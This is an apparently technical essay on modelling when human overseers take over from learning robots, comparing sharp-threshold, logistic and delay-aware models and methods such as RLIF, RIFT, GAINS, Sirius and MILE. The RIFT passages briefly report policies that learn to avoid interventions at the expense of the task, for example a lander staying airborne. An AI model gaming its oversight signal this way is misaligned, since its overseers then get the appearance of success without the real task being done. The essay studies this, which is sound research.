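The warehouse log contains no lapses, but we can't rule them out by fitting models to it. A logistic model with c = 3, s = 0.87 and a 4 per cent rate for both kinds of lapse fits about as well as the true model, with a log-likelihood of −210.2 compared with −209.9. But for a disaster with a shortfall of 10, the model with lapses predicts that the overseer does nothing 4 times in 100, over 40 times as often as the true model predicts.

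Estimating m therefore requires actions so bad that an attentive overseer would never hesitate to stop them. A simulator is a safe place to stage them. If the overseer stops 100 out of 100 such actions, m is probably below 3 per cent. Estimating the false-alarm rate f is harder, because even an action with no shortfall is only c/s noise scales below the threshold. In the warehouse that is three noise scales, where hesitation alone produces a takeover 4.7 per cent of the time, which makes a small f hard to detect.

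Lapses also tend to last for several steps. If the cart drags a pallet along a rack for ten steps while the overseer is on the phone, a model with m = 2 per cent treats this as ten separate lapses and subtracts 39 from the log-likelihood, which removes most of the benefit of including a miss rate. Treating the whole stretch as one decision reduces the penalty to 3.9, but someone then has to decide where each stretch begins and ends.

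### Equal error rates and counting contradictions

Adding m and f to the sharp rule gives a simpler model with no hesitation at all. Suppose both rates equal e. Every row that agrees with the rule then has probability 1 − e, and every row that contradicts it has probability e. If K of the N rows contradict a particular threshold, the log-likelihood is

(N − K) ln(1 − e) + K ln e = N ln(1 − e) − K ln((1 − e)/e).

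When e is below one half, ln((1 − e)/e) is positive, and each extra contradiction lowers the log-likelihood by that amount. The best threshold is therefore the one with the fewest contradictions, whatever the exact value of e. This means that fitting the sharp rule to an inconsistent overseer by counting contradictions is a maximum-likelihood method if the overseer's errors are unrelated to the size of the shortfall.

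For a given threshold, the best value of e is K/N. The warehouse log has at least 83 contradictions in 500 rows, so e is 16.6 per cent and the log-likelihood is −224.7. The logistic model has the same number of parameters and reaches −209.9, so the log is nearly three million times as probable under it. The flat model fits worse because it predicts about 17 interventions in 100 for each of A, B and C, while the overseer made 5, 12 and 27. A learner who uses the flat model has no more reason to prefer A to C than one who minimises a hinge loss.

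The equivalence no longer holds if the two rates differ. An intervention that the rule forbids then carries a penalty of ln((1 − m)/f), and a non-intervention that it forbids carries a penalty of ln((1 − f)/m). Suppose the overseer is inattentive but almost never presses the button by accident, with m = 0.2 and f = 0.01. A forbidden intervention then counts 2.7 times as much as a forbidden non-intervention. The overseer's 27 interventions on manoeuvre C now narrowly outweigh the 73 times the overseer let it pass, so the best threshold drops from between 2 and 4 to between 1 and 2. This changes the result for C even though the log is the same.

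Fitting the two rates to the warehouse data gives f = 14.7 per cent and m = 19.5 per cent, and the threshold returns to between 2 and 4. The log-likelihood improves only to −223.7, so allowing unequal rates does not fix the flat model's poor fit.

### RLIF

RLIF is the main system based on a sharp threshold with constant error rates. Its simulated overseer intervenes with probability 0.95 if the reference value of the overseer's action exceeds that of the policy's action by more than the threshold, and with probability 0.05 otherwise. Both m and f are therefore 5 per cent.

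Luo and colleagues train the learner without fitting this rule, using a reward of −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step. The expected penalty is 0.95 for an action past the threshold and 0.05 for an acceptable one, so acceptable actions look slightly worse and bad actions slightly better than they would without errors, but their order doesn't change. The theoretical analysis therefore requires only that the 0.95 probability, which they call β, be above one half. Counting contradictions is valid under the same condition.

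The order stays the same when β is only just above one half, but it takes much longer to learn. With β = 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.6 for a bad action and 0.4 for an acceptable one. Because the gap is smaller and the penalties are more random, a learner needs about 100 times as many rows to tell the two apart with the same confidence.

A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent applies at every step, so a flawless policy that stayed in control for 1,000 steps would trigger about 50 interventions. Luo and colleagues' real robot receives ten commands a second, so a person with this false-alarm rate would interrupt perfect work every two seconds on average, which few people do. Even in an episode of 50 steps, the longest the researchers allowed on the robot, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 92 per cent.

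In practice, Luo and colleagues also replaced the fixed threshold with a relative one, under which the policy's action fails if it is worth less than 97 per cent of the overseer's action. The threshold c is then 3 per cent of the value of the overseer's action, so it is 6 when that action is worth 200 and 0.6 when it is worth 20. This works only when values are positive. If the overseer's action is worth −10, the policy's action must be worth at least −9.7 to pass, so even an identical action fails.

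Luo and colleagues compared value-based timing with random timing on walking, hopping and pen tasks. The table gives averages over three levels of expert. Scores for the pen task are success rates, while a score of 100 on the walking and hopping tasks matches a reference expert.

| Task | RLIF, value-based timing | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger | Imitating the initial demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
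| Rotating a pen | 77.8 | 35.1 | 54.0 | 54.1 |
| Walker | 103.8 | 67.1 | 36.8 | 44.5 |
| Hopper | 108.5 | 90.9 | 48.7 | 64.8 |

How much timing matters depends on the expert, which the averages don't show. On the walking task with the strongest expert, random timing scored 106.5 and value-based timing 109.0. With the weakest expert, the scores were 19.1 and 102.9. Timing probably made little difference with the strong expert because even random takeovers fill the data with good actions. When the expert's actions are poor, most of the useful information is in when the expert takes over.

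These results provide little evidence about flat errors, because the comparison covers only β = 0.95 and timing that carries no information. Luo and colleagues also did not simulate an overseer who hesitates near the threshold.

They did test an overseer with poor judgement. For the weakest walking expert, they replaced the reference values with ones learned from worse data, and the score fell from 102.9 to 66.8 and then to 33.6. An overseer with the wrong values misjudges the same action in the same way every time, so this kind of mistake is neither a lapse nor hesitation, and more data will not average it out.

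Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a robot arm with a 3D mouse. Touching the mouse gave the person control of the arm, so an accidental touch would have produced a penalty too. The arm learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in six rounds, or about 20 minutes, and succeeded in all 20 test trials. It learned to unfold a cloth in seven rounds, with 95 per cent success. The method evidently tolerates whatever mistakes the person made, but Luo and colleagues did not measure how often they occurred, so the results are not evidence for a mistake rate of 5 per cent.

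### Later tests of RLIF

RLIF's case for learning from when people intervene rests partly on the claim that their corrections can be poor, which *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) supports. In one of its robot tasks, HG-DAgger did well at first, but its success rate fell to 40 per cent as more poor corrections entered the data. A method that balanced imitation against reinforcement learning held a success rate of 100 per cent after an hour.

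Pronovost and colleagues tested missed and spurious takeovers most directly, by adding both to a simulated overseer with an emergency stop. They compared RLIF with their own method, RIFT, which penalises interventions as RLIF does but also penalises departures from the robot's initial policy. The table shows the percentage of successful landings in a lunar lander simulation. The error rate is per step for missed stops and per episode for false alarms.

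| Error rate | RLIF, missed stops | RIFT, missed stops | RLIF, false alarms | RIFT, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 99 | 66 | 99 |
| 40% | 58 | 99 | 58 | 97 |
| 80% | 31 | 99 | 47 | 92 |
| 95% | 53 | 97 | 38 | 85 |
| 99% | 20 | 95 | 59 | 61 |

Missed stops barely affect RIFT. Pronovost and colleagues explain that a miss rate of m reduces the average penalty for a bad action from 1 to 1 − m without changing its direction. The overseer also gets another chance at the next step. If the lander descends too fast for 20 steps and the overseer has an independent 95 per cent chance of missing each one, there is still a 64 per cent chance of a stop. A person on the phone would miss all 20, so these results probably understate the effect of real inattention.

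False alarms do more damage because they cut episodes short. If the false-alarm rate is f per step, the chance of at least one in an episode of T steps is 1 − (1 − f)^T, which is why Pronovost and colleagues measure false alarms over whole episodes. Measured this way, RLIF's rate of 5 per cent per step exceeds the highest level in the table for episodes of 90 steps or more. However, RLIF's overseer gives control back after a few steps, so its false alarms interrupt an episode without ending it.

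It's hard to say how much either error hurts RLIF, because its results have 95 per cent confidence intervals of ±14 to 25 percentage points and don't fall steadily as errors increase. Even with a perfect overseer, RLIF landed only two-thirds of the time, since staying in the air also avoids interventions. Pronovost and colleagues describe RIFT as consistently better, and it is at every error level except 99 per cent false alarms, where the difference is negligible.

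They also found that the way the learner records a stop matters. If it treats a stop as the natural end of the task, it counts no reward beyond that point, and this loss can outweigh every other consideration. In one test they set the penalty for interventions to zero, and the policy still learned to avoid interventions at the expense of landing. Their remedy is to end the episode but still count the estimated value of the next state, so that an accidental stop doesn't make the learner undervalue a promising approach.

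All the overseers in those tests were programs. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had people decide when to intervene. They criticise RLIF for treating each intervention as a precise label. GAINS uses the same kind of penalty but estimates the whole range of totals that might follow an action, while RLIF estimates only the average. GAINS then compares several actions and picks the one with the best results in the lower part of its range. Zhang and colleagues report a 22 per cent higher success rate than a version of RLIF that they had strengthened with rewards for success and penalties for safety violations. On a cabinet-opening task, the original RLIF kept up with the strengthened version for about 3,000 training steps and then deteriorated rapidly.

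On a real robot, RLIF did poorly at inserting a USB plug, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to late or inaccurate interventions when the operator couldn't see the plug clearly. GAINS passed 90 per cent success on both of its real tasks within an hour, but it doesn't estimate m, f or s, so its success doesn't show whether the operators were hesitating or lapsing. Its caution also gives false alarms more weight. If a false alarm spoils 5 per cent of an action's possible outcomes, and the action is scored on the worst half, false alarms make up 10 per cent of the outcomes used in the score. This does no harm as long as false alarms are equally common for every action, but an operator who tends to grab the controls whenever the arm moves fast would train GAINS to move slowly.

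## Allowing for late takeovers

When the overseer takes over late, the learner attributes the takeover to a later action than the one that prompted it. Unlike hesitation and lapses, delay always shifts the attribution in the same direction, so a longer log increases the learner's confidence in the wrong answer instead of correcting the error.

Suppose a cart starts scraping along a rack and makes 15 bad actions in a row, each with a shortfall of 7, before the overseer takes over. If the learner attributes the takeover only to the last action, scraping has an apparent intervention rate of 1 in 15, or log-odds of −2.6. That is close to the log-odds of −2.9 for manoeuvre A in the warehouse log, even though manoeuvre A has no shortfall.

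Fitting either kind of model then leads to the conclusion that the overseer tolerates scraping. Under the sharp rule, a threshold below 7 contradicts 14 of the 15 rows, while a threshold of 7 or more contradicts only one. Under the logistic model with s = 1, fixing the shortfall of each scraping step at its true value of 7 gives an estimated threshold of 9.6, and fixing the threshold at its true value of 3 gives an estimated shortfall of 0.4.

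Raising the noise scale s doesn't fix this. With a threshold of 3 and a shortfall of 7, the predicted chance of a takeover is 98 per cent when s is 1. It falls towards 50 per cent as s grows, but never below it, and the rate in the log is 7 per cent. If the learner is inferring the shortfall, more noise makes the estimate worse. With s = 2, the same log-odds imply a shortfall of −2.3, which would mean that scraping was better than what the overseer would have done.

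A miss rate of 93 per cent would match the count, but it wouldn't describe an attentive overseer who reacts late. Someone who misses 93 per cent of bad steps at random would intervene during a five-step scrape only 29 per cent of the time. An attentive overseer with a delay of 14 steps always intervenes, but only after the scrape is over. The log then contains no interventions during scraping, and the learner attributes the takeovers to the ordinary driving that followed.

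Late takeovers also cause problems for methods that copy approved actions. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced IWR, which Korkmaz and Bıyık compared with MILE. IWR draws half of each training batch from the overseer's corrections and half from the actions the overseer let pass. Mandlekar and colleagues include the approved actions because a policy trained only on corrections can change so much between rounds that it makes a new set of mistakes. But IWR makes no allowance for delay, so all 15 scraping actions would go into the training data as examples to copy.

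Reinforcement learning can in principle handle late takeovers better, because a penalty also lowers the value of the earlier actions that led to it. In RLIF with γ = 0.99, an action that makes a takeover certain 14 steps later has a value of about −0.87, close to the full penalty of −1. Many runs are still needed to identify which earlier action was responsible, and in simulations by Pronovost and colleagues, RLIF almost never succeeded once the delay reached 32 steps.

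### Fixed windows

The simplest remedy is to mark a fixed stretch of actions before each takeover as bad. In Expert Intervention Learning, Spencer and colleagues mark the last fraction α_L of the robot's actions as bad and the earlier ones as good enough. They can also mark the first fraction α_E of the overseer's recovery as bad, since the overseer may take over in a state that the robot should never have reached. The robot can still learn from the recovery, because every action in such a state can have a cost above the limit B while the overseer's action still has the lowest cost.

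In their driving experiments, Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 steps as bad and set α_E to zero. In a run of 60 steps, that makes α_L a quarter. They chose 15 mainly because the car planned 15 steps ahead. By the time it reached a bad state, it had typically been planning to go there for about that long. They expected the driver's reaction time to be much shorter.

Sirius, a method for robot arms, bases its window on the operator's reaction delay. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) observed that their operator took about two seconds, or roughly 15 robot actions, to react. Sirius gives the 15 actions before each takeover zero weight in training. It also raises the weight of the corrections until they make up half of the training data, and keeps the original demonstrations' share unchanged. If a log contains 10 per cent demonstrations, 10 per cent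 corrections, 10 per cent actions from just before takeovers and 70 per cent other robot actions, their weights are 1, 5, 0 and 0.57.

Giving an action zero weight is milder than marking it as bad. The policy no longer copies the scrape, but it isn't taught to avoid it either. This alone seems to help, because when Liu and colleagues treated the actions before takeovers as ordinary robot actions, the policy did worse on both of their simulated tasks (fitting a nut over a peg and hanging a tool on a hook). They also tried a reinforcement learning algorithm with a small penalty for the states just before a takeover. It did much worse than Sirius on the same data, but the two algorithms differ in too many other ways for this to show that ignoring the actions is better than penalising them.

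Each task had only one operator, so the two-second figure may not suit other operators. The number of actions in two seconds also depends on the robot. It is 15 for the Sirius arm, but 40 for a robot that receives 20 commands a second.

A window can also be too long. Suppose each of the cart's runs has 30 steps of ordinary driving, 15 steps of slowing down for an aisle, and 15 steps of scraping, followed by a takeover.

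| Window (steps) | Scraping actions marked bad, of 15 | Slowing actions marked bad, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 22 | 15 | 7 |
| 30 | 15 | 15 |

A 30-step window marks 15 good actions as bad, so the cart may learn to enter the aisle at full speed. A learner that counts contradictions gets both verdicts right with any window from 8 to 22 steps, so the window doesn't have to be exact. Runs in which the cart slows down and then enters without a takeover also help. If only one run in five ends in a takeover, a 30-step window marks slowing as bad just 20 per cent of the time.

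A fixed window for late takeovers works well only if the overseer's delay is about the same each time. If an overseer sometimes reacts within 5 steps and sometimes needs 30, any single window will be too long for some takeovers and too short for others.

### Sub-goals and backtracking

In *Learning from Interventions using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning*, Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2019) include an unknown reaction delay, k*, in the overseer's rule. Their overseer takes over at step t if the action at step t − k* seemed too likely to end in catastrophe. They change what the policy learns so that the delay matters less, without estimating k*.

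The policy has two levels. The upper level predicts a sub-goal, a summary of where the car should be k steps from now, and the lower level chooses an action to get there. Suppose a car drifts out of its lane and the driver corrects it a second late. The steering during that second is a bad example, but the car is soon back where it should be. A policy trained to predict that later position is less affected by the late correction.

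This requires k to be long enough for the car to have recovered, but short enough for the lower level to be able to reach the sub-goal. Bi and colleagues tried values from 1 to 15 at four steps a second, and k = 5, or 1.25 seconds, worked best.

They also rewrite the log, a method they call backtracking. When the overseer takes over, the learner goes back M steps to an action assumed to be fine and replaces the actions in between with a gradual transition to the overseer's correction. If the wheel was straight six steps ago and the overseer turns it to 0.6, the new steering values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on. The policy learns to start turning before the overseer did. M is another fixed window, but an error in M matters less here because the earliest actions in the window hardly change.

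In a simulated town with 80 other vehicles, each technique increased the time and distance the car drove between interventions, and using both increased them the most. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation of what the expert wanted is a heuristic. The approximation also works only if the overseer drives after taking over. After an emergency stop, the car's later position is where it stopped, and there's no steering to interpolate towards.

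### A likelihood that sums over delays

A learner can avoid choosing one delay by giving each possible delay a probability. Let p(u) be the chance that the action at step u makes the overseer decide to take over, if nothing has done so already. This is the logistic or probit chance from before. Let q(d) be the chance that the takeover then follows d steps later. The takeover at step t could have come from the action at that step, the one before it, or any earlier one, so the learner adds up the possibilities:

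P(takeover at t) = Σ_d q(d) · p(t − d) · Π_{u < t − d} (1 − p(u)).

The product is the chance that none of the actions before step t − d prompted a takeover. For a run of T steps without a takeover, the likelihood is 1 minus the sum of the takeover probabilities for steps 1 to T. The learner multiplies the likelihoods of all the runs and looks for the c, s and delay distribution that maximize the result. Delays can't be negative and are occasionally very long, so a skewed distribution such as the lognormal is a sensible choice for q.

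In the earlier 60-step run, scraping starts at step 46 and the takeover comes at step 60. As s goes to zero, p(u) goes to 1 for actions past the threshold and to 0 for the rest, so only the first action past the threshold can have prompted the takeover. If c is below 7 but above the shortfall of slowing down, that action is at step 46 and the likelihood is q(14). If c is 7 or more, no action in the run could have prompted a takeover and the likelihood is zero. If c is so low that slowing down counts as a mistake, the likelihood is q(29), which is small for an overseer who usually reacts in about 15 steps. The likelihood is therefore highest when scraping counts as a mistake and slowing down does not, which is the right conclusion. Under the plain sharp rule, the same run implied that scraping was acceptable.

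The 14 later scraping actions don't affect this result. The overseer had already decided to take over, so the model counts them as neither approved nor bad.

When p(u) isn't 0 or 1, the formula divides the blame. In this example, the takeover comes at step 4:

| Step | Action | Chance of prompting a takeover | Delay it implies | Chance of that delay | Share of the blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
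| 1 | Slows down | 2% | 3 steps | 20% | 2% |
| 2 | Clips a rack | 60% | 2 steps | 40% | 96% |
| 3 | Straightens up | 5% | 1 step | 30% | 2% |
| 4 | Drives on | 2% | none | 10% | under 1% |

A learner that starts with no information about the four actions, and gives each a 10 per cent chance of prompting a takeover, would assign only 41 per cent of the blame to the clip. If the cart often slows down or straightens up in other runs without a takeover following, the learner's estimates for those actions fall and the clip's share grows.

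This only works if the actions occur in different combinations. If the cart always slows down one step before it clips the rack, the warehouse can't tell from the log whether the overseer objects to the clip or is slower to respond and objects to slowing down. To settle this, it could measure the delay separately by staging obvious failures in a simulator, as it would to estimate the miss rate, and timing the overseer's responses. People who expect a test will probably react faster than they would on an ordinary shift, so the overseer should have the usual number of carts to watch.

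### Learning which actions were to blame

Recent work also tries to identify which actions in a long window led to the takeover. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) assumes that the overseer adds up the costs of the last w actions and takes over when the total exceeds a tolerance α. If each scraping step has a cost of 0.5, a focused overseer with α = 1 takes over at the third step, and a distracted one with α = 7 at the fifteenth.

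The learner isn't given the costs, so it compares stretches of w actions. Suppose one stretch ended in a takeover when the overseer's tolerance was 5, and another passed without one when the tolerance was 3. The first stretch's cost must have been more than 5 and the second's at most 3, so the first was worse. If the tolerances were swapped, either stretch could be the worse one, so the learner leaves such pairs out.

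The learner fits a cost for each action from many of these pairs, using a logistic model of the difference between the two totals. Scraping appears mostly in stretches with takeovers, so it gets a high cost, while slowing down for an aisle appears in stretches with and without takeovers, so it can't explain the difference. The policy then learns to copy the overseer's corrections and to avoid high-cost actions everywhere else.

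Comparisons alone worked poorly because they put too few constraints on the costs. Zhu and colleagues also altered the overseer's actions by random amounts and trained the cost function to return the size of the alteration. This gives the overseer's action a cost of zero and fixes the unit, as a known cost does in the warehouse. The method assumes that a large departure from the overseer's action is always worse than a small one, which isn't true when two different routes are equally good.

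Zhu and colleagues tested the method in simulated driving on a highway, at a roundabout and at an intersection, and with a simulated humanoid robot. It did better than methods that ignore delay, and they report fewer crashes without a loss of performance. They found that late takeovers were generally less useful for training than prompt ones, since a late takeover mostly demonstrates how to get out of trouble.

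The length of the window still has to be set by hand, and the learner also requires a value of α for each takeover. Human experts supplied this value by reporting their tolerance afterwards, which assumes that people can roughly judge in hindsight how late they were. This may not hold for an overseer who was on the phone and didn't notice when the trouble started.

High tolerance is also different from slow reactions. In this model, a sufficiently serious mistake triggers a takeover at once, however distracted the overseer is. But an overseer who needs two seconds to reach a button will be two seconds late even when the mistake is disastrous. The comparisons can still be correct in that case, as long as the window extends back to the mistake.

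### Early takeovers and deliberate waiting

Overseers sometimes take over before any mistake happens. For example, an overseer sees a cart heading for a rack, expects that it won't turn, and takes control, though the cart may have been about to turn. The cart's last action was fine, and the bad action that the overseer feared isn't in the log. A delay distribution can only assign blame to actions already taken, so a 15-step window spreads the blame over 15 acceptable actions. Allowing negative delays wouldn't help, because the actions after the takeover are the overseer's own.

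Windows have this problem even in the studies that use them. The operators in Sirius took over when the robot had behaved badly or was about to, and the method gives the preceding actions zero weight in both cases. MILE is better suited to early takeovers, because Korkmaz and Bıyık assume the overseer is responding to a prediction of the robot's next action. It also helps to log the action the robot proposed separately from the one it carried out, as *Physical AI* recommends. If the log shows that the cart was about to turn, the learner can tell that the overseer's prediction was wrong.

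Overseers also wait on purpose. Zhu and colleagues noticed that their experts sometimes saw the agent slowly going wrong but held back in case it recovered, and sometimes took over too late to prevent a crash. Unlike a reaction time, this delay depends on what the agent does next, and there is no takeover if it recovers.

Suppose the overseer dislikes it when the cart clips a rack, but always gives it a few seconds to straighten up, and the cart recovers nine times out of ten. The log shows one takeover for every ten clips, or log-odds of −2.2, which is between the values for manoeuvres A and B. The likelihood above counts the nine recoveries as evidence that clipping is acceptable, because it assumes that an overseer who decides to take over always does so. A rule based on accumulated cost or recent progress is more plausible here, and Teegavarapu and colleagues found that robots were making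 less progress before takeovers than at other times.

To help distinguish waiting from slow reactions, the learner can use the log to compare how often the overseer took over after mistakes that the cart soon corrected and after mistakes that it didn't. A slow overseer will take over about equally often in both cases, while one who is waiting will take over mostly when the cart doesn't soon correct its mistake.

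Overseers are also likely to wait longer as training goes on. Zhu and colleagues expect overseers to trust a policy more as it improves, so they raised the target tolerance as they collected data. A delay distribution estimated in the first week may therefore underestimate delays in the tenth, when the same overseer gives the cart more time to correct itself.

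## Checking a model against real overseers

The warehouse overseer follows a logistic model by construction, but a real overseer may not. Good training results don't show that the model is accurate, because a policy can improve even under a poor model. It's better to test the model's predictions directly, starting with the easiest test.

### Plotting the intervention rate

An analyst can sort the log by estimated shortfall, divide it into groups of about 100 rows, and plot the share of interventions in each group. A sharp rule produces a step from 0 to 1, which hesitation turns into a slope. A false-alarm rate keeps the left end above 0, and a miss rate keeps the right end below 1. The plot needs to extend well past the threshold in both directions to distinguish these effects. The warehouse log stops at manoeuvre E, where the overseer intervened 88 per cent of the time, so that figure could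 be a point on a slope or the ceiling set by a 12 per cent miss rate.

A slope doesn't prove that the overseer is noisy, because errors in the estimated shortfalls can also make a step look like a slope. Suppose an overseer always intervenes above a shortfall of exactly 3, but the learner's estimates have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1.7. If true shortfalls are spread evenly, 28 per cent of the actions with an estimated shortfall of 2 have a true shortfall above 3. The plot would then look almost the same as the one from the warehouse log, where the overseer stopped manoeuvre C 27 times in 100. Staging a few actions with known shortfalls avoids this problem.

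Combining several people's logs can have the same effect. If ten overseers have sharp thresholds spread between 1 and 5, their combined plot is a gentle slope that describes none of them, so each overseer needs a separate plot. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people working through 400 tasks with a software agent that operates websites. They sorted the participants into four styles of supervision, and one group's data contained no interventions.

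### Scoring predictions on new data

The next step is to fit each model to part of the log and compute the log-likelihood of the rest. Neighbouring steps in a run are nearly identical, so each run should go entirely into one part or the other, as in the split Guo and colleagues used. If the model has to work for new overseers, all of an overseer's runs should go into the same part.

The wrong model can score better on a small test set. On new decisions by the warehouse overseer, the true logistic model scores an average of 0.03 per decision better than the sharp rule with a 16.6 per cent error rate. With 50 new decisions, the sharp rule scores better about one time in six. The logistic model's average advantage reaches twice its standard error at about 230 decisions. Distinguishing the logistic model from the probit would take tens of thousands of decisions, so that choice is rarely worth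 testing.

A model should also be calibrated, meaning that overseers intervene on about 20 per cent of the actions to which it gives a 20 per cent chance of intervention. But a calibrated model can still miss important differences between actions. With separate error rates, the sharp rule gives manoeuvres A, B and C a 14.7 per cent chance each. This is the overseer's average rate for the three, so the rule is perfectly calibrated on them, even though the overseer stops C far more often than A. Checking calibration separately at each level of shortfall would reveal the difference.

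### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of steps predicted correctly, is a poor measure when interventions are rare. In the test data Guo and colleagues used, people intervened on about 15 per cent of steps, so a program that always predicts "no intervention" is 85.3 per cent accurate, the same as the best model they trained.

Precision and recall distinguish the trained model from the program that never predicts an intervention. Precision is the share of a model's alarms that are right, and recall is the share of real interventions it catches. F1, their harmonic mean, is high only when both are high. The trained model had an F1 of 0.302, and the program had an F1 of zero. With 251 test steps, these scores imply that the trained model caught 8 of 37 interventions and raised 8 false alarms. These cancel out in the accuracy score, so the model and the program are equally accurate.

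F1 scores also need a baseline for comparison. Always predicting an intervention scored 0.257 on the same data, higher than Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o, two of the three commercial language models that Guo and colleagues tested without extra training. Both models are now old.

F1 and accuracy both reduce a predicted probability to a yes or no, so with a cut-off of one half they treat 20 and 40 per cent as the same prediction. If an overseer's probability of intervening never exceeds 40 per cent, a correct model would predict no interventions at that cut-off, and its F1 would be zero. Log-likelihood is therefore the better score for choosing between sharp and smooth models.

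### MILE's predictions for ten people

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE's probit model with ten participants, aged 20 to 28, on the WidowX block task. Participants first practised with the controls and watched the robot's initial policy. In one experiment, they then supervised five runs before the robot retrained. In the other, they supervised five rounds of two runs, with retraining after each round, and received no instructions about how often to intervene.

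The probit model predicted interventions better than a baseline that always predicted "no intervention" and a neural network trained on the interventions from earlier rounds. Participants intervened about 30 to 40 per cent of the time, so the baseline would be right 60 to 70 per cent of the time. The neural network had little training data, with only two runs per round, and the robot's policy had changed since those rounds. The probit model's advantage over the network suggests that the assumptions in MILE help when data are scarce, but the network might predict better with a larger log.

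The study doesn't test whether a probit curve is better than a sharp threshold. Testing this would require a third predictor that keeps MILE's estimated gap between the overseer's action and the robot's expected action, but replaces the curve with a step and two error rates. Korkmaz and Bıyık could make this comparison without recruiting new participants, because only the last stage of the model changes.

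### Repeating identical situations

Even when a smooth curve predicts interventions well, its smoothness could come from something the log leaves out, such as the colleague behind the rack, rather than from fluctuating judgement. Showing the overseer the same recording twice can distinguish between these explanations.

If the error is new each time, the overseer will make the same decision about manoeuvre C twice with probability 0.27² + 0.73², or 61 per cent. If something in the recording determines the decision, the two decisions will always agree. Agreement of 80 per cent would mean that about half the variation comes from the recording. A hundred pairs of decisions would measure agreement to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to tell these cases apart.

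The recording has to show everything the overseer could see at the time. A scene rebuilt from the log would leave out the colleague, who isn't in the log. Showing the overseer both versions would still be useful. If the overseer is consistent when shown the full video but not when shown the rebuilt scene, adding a column to the log would be a better fix than increasing the model's noise scale.

People may remember a repeated clip, so it helps to mix the repeats with other clips and show some on another day. Decisions that agree within a day but not between days suggest that the threshold changes with mood or fatigue. A person watching a video has less at stake than one watching a real cart, so the threshold from this test may not apply to real carts.

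### Testing whether history matters

The last check is whether adding recent history to the model, such as the total shortfall over the last ten steps, improves the held-out log-likelihood. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model uses only the current state, while people may wait to see whether a failure is recoverable.

Teegavarapu and colleagues tested the role of history with the eight people in their pilot study, all of whom had controlled robots remotely before. Each person supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks while it learned, for 24 runs in all. To measure how well the robot was doing, Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a separate policy and value function for each task. The value function, V*(s), estimates the value of state s if the robot acts optimally from then on.

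By this measure, the robot's actions were about equally good whether or not someone was intervening. But V* had usually levelled off or fallen before a takeover, and this held for all eight participants. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore proposed the following rule for the chance of an intervention at step t:

- α, if V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ
- β, otherwise.

k is the number of steps over which the overseer judges progress, and δ is the least progress that counts as adequate. Like RLIF's rule, this rule has a sharp threshold and flat error rates, but it applies the threshold to progress instead of an action's shortfall.

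Suppose a cart earns a reward of 1 on delivery and nothing before that. With a discount factor of 0.99, its value is 0.605 when it is 50 steps from the destination and 0.669 when it is 40 steps away, so ten good steps raise the value by 0.064. If the cart spends those ten steps stuck behind a pallet, the value doesn't rise, and any δ between 0 and 0.064 separates the two cases. But ten good steps raise the value by only 0.014 when the cart starts 200 steps away. With δ = 0.03, the rule would treat a distant cart as stalled even if it were driving perfectly. Measuring progress as a percentage change in value would avoid this.

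Teegavarapu and colleagues tried every k from 1 to 32 and values of δ from −0.5 to 0.5, and chose the pair with the highest F1. They used the same pair for all participants and tasks. They set α and β from the intervention rates in the data.

They report the precision and recall in the table. The other two columns follow from these if people intervened on 8.4 per cent of the test steps, the rate implied by the random predictor's precision.

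| Predictor | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | – | 0 | 0 | 91.6% |
| Random, at the human rate | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.084 | 84.7% |
| Always intervene | 0.084 | 1 | 0.154 | 8.4% |
| Action suboptimality | 0.114 | 0.449 | 0.181 | 66.1% |
| Stalled progress | 0.175 | 0.606 | 0.272 | 72.8% |

Never predicting an intervention gives the highest accuracy, followed by random guessing. Stalled progress clearly has the highest F1 score, while action suboptimality scores only slightly higher than always predicting an intervention.

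Even so, more than four in five of the progress model's alarms are wrong. In 1,000 steps with 84 interventions, it raises about 290 alarms, of which 51 are right. Scoring each step separately makes the model look worse than it is. If the robot stalls for ten steps and the overseer takes over on the last one, nine of the ten alarms count as false even though the model detected the stall. The timing score used by Guo and colleagues penalizes near misses less, because the penalty for an early alarm grows with the square of how many steps early it is.

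The scores also give rough error rates. An overseer who matched them would intervene on 17.5 per cent of stalled steps, missing the other 82.5 per cent, and on 4.6 per cent of steps that weren't stalled. If the errors are independent, this overseer would still take over in 85 per cent of ten-step stalls. RLIF's simulated overseer intervenes on 95 per cent of bad steps, which makes it far quicker than these people were.

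### What the progress result leaves open

The two predictors differ in what the overseer judges, but not in the shape of the noise. Each either raises an alarm or doesn't, and neither allows the chance of an intervention to rise gradually as things get worse. Deciding between sharp and smooth models would require fitting both a two-rate step and a logistic curve to the same log, each once with shortfall and once with progress as the input. No one seems to have done this for human overseers yet, although the Q-OIL data would support it.

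Nor does the result show that overseers ignore shortfalls. In a task with no randomness and a reward only at the end, progress over k steps satisfies

ln V*(sₜ) − ln V*(sₜ₋ₖ) = k ln(1/γ) + Σ ln(Q*(s, a)/V*(s)),

where the sum covers the k actions taken. Each term in the sum is zero for an optimal action and negative for a worse one, so the sum is a running total of shortfalls measured against the best action. A single wasted step lowers the value by 1 per cent when γ is 0.99, which is easy to lose among the errors of a learned value function. Twenty wasted steps lower it by 18 per cent. The participants may have been judging progress, or they may have been adding up small shortfalls, as the overseers modelled by Zhu and colleagues and by Baur and colleagues do.

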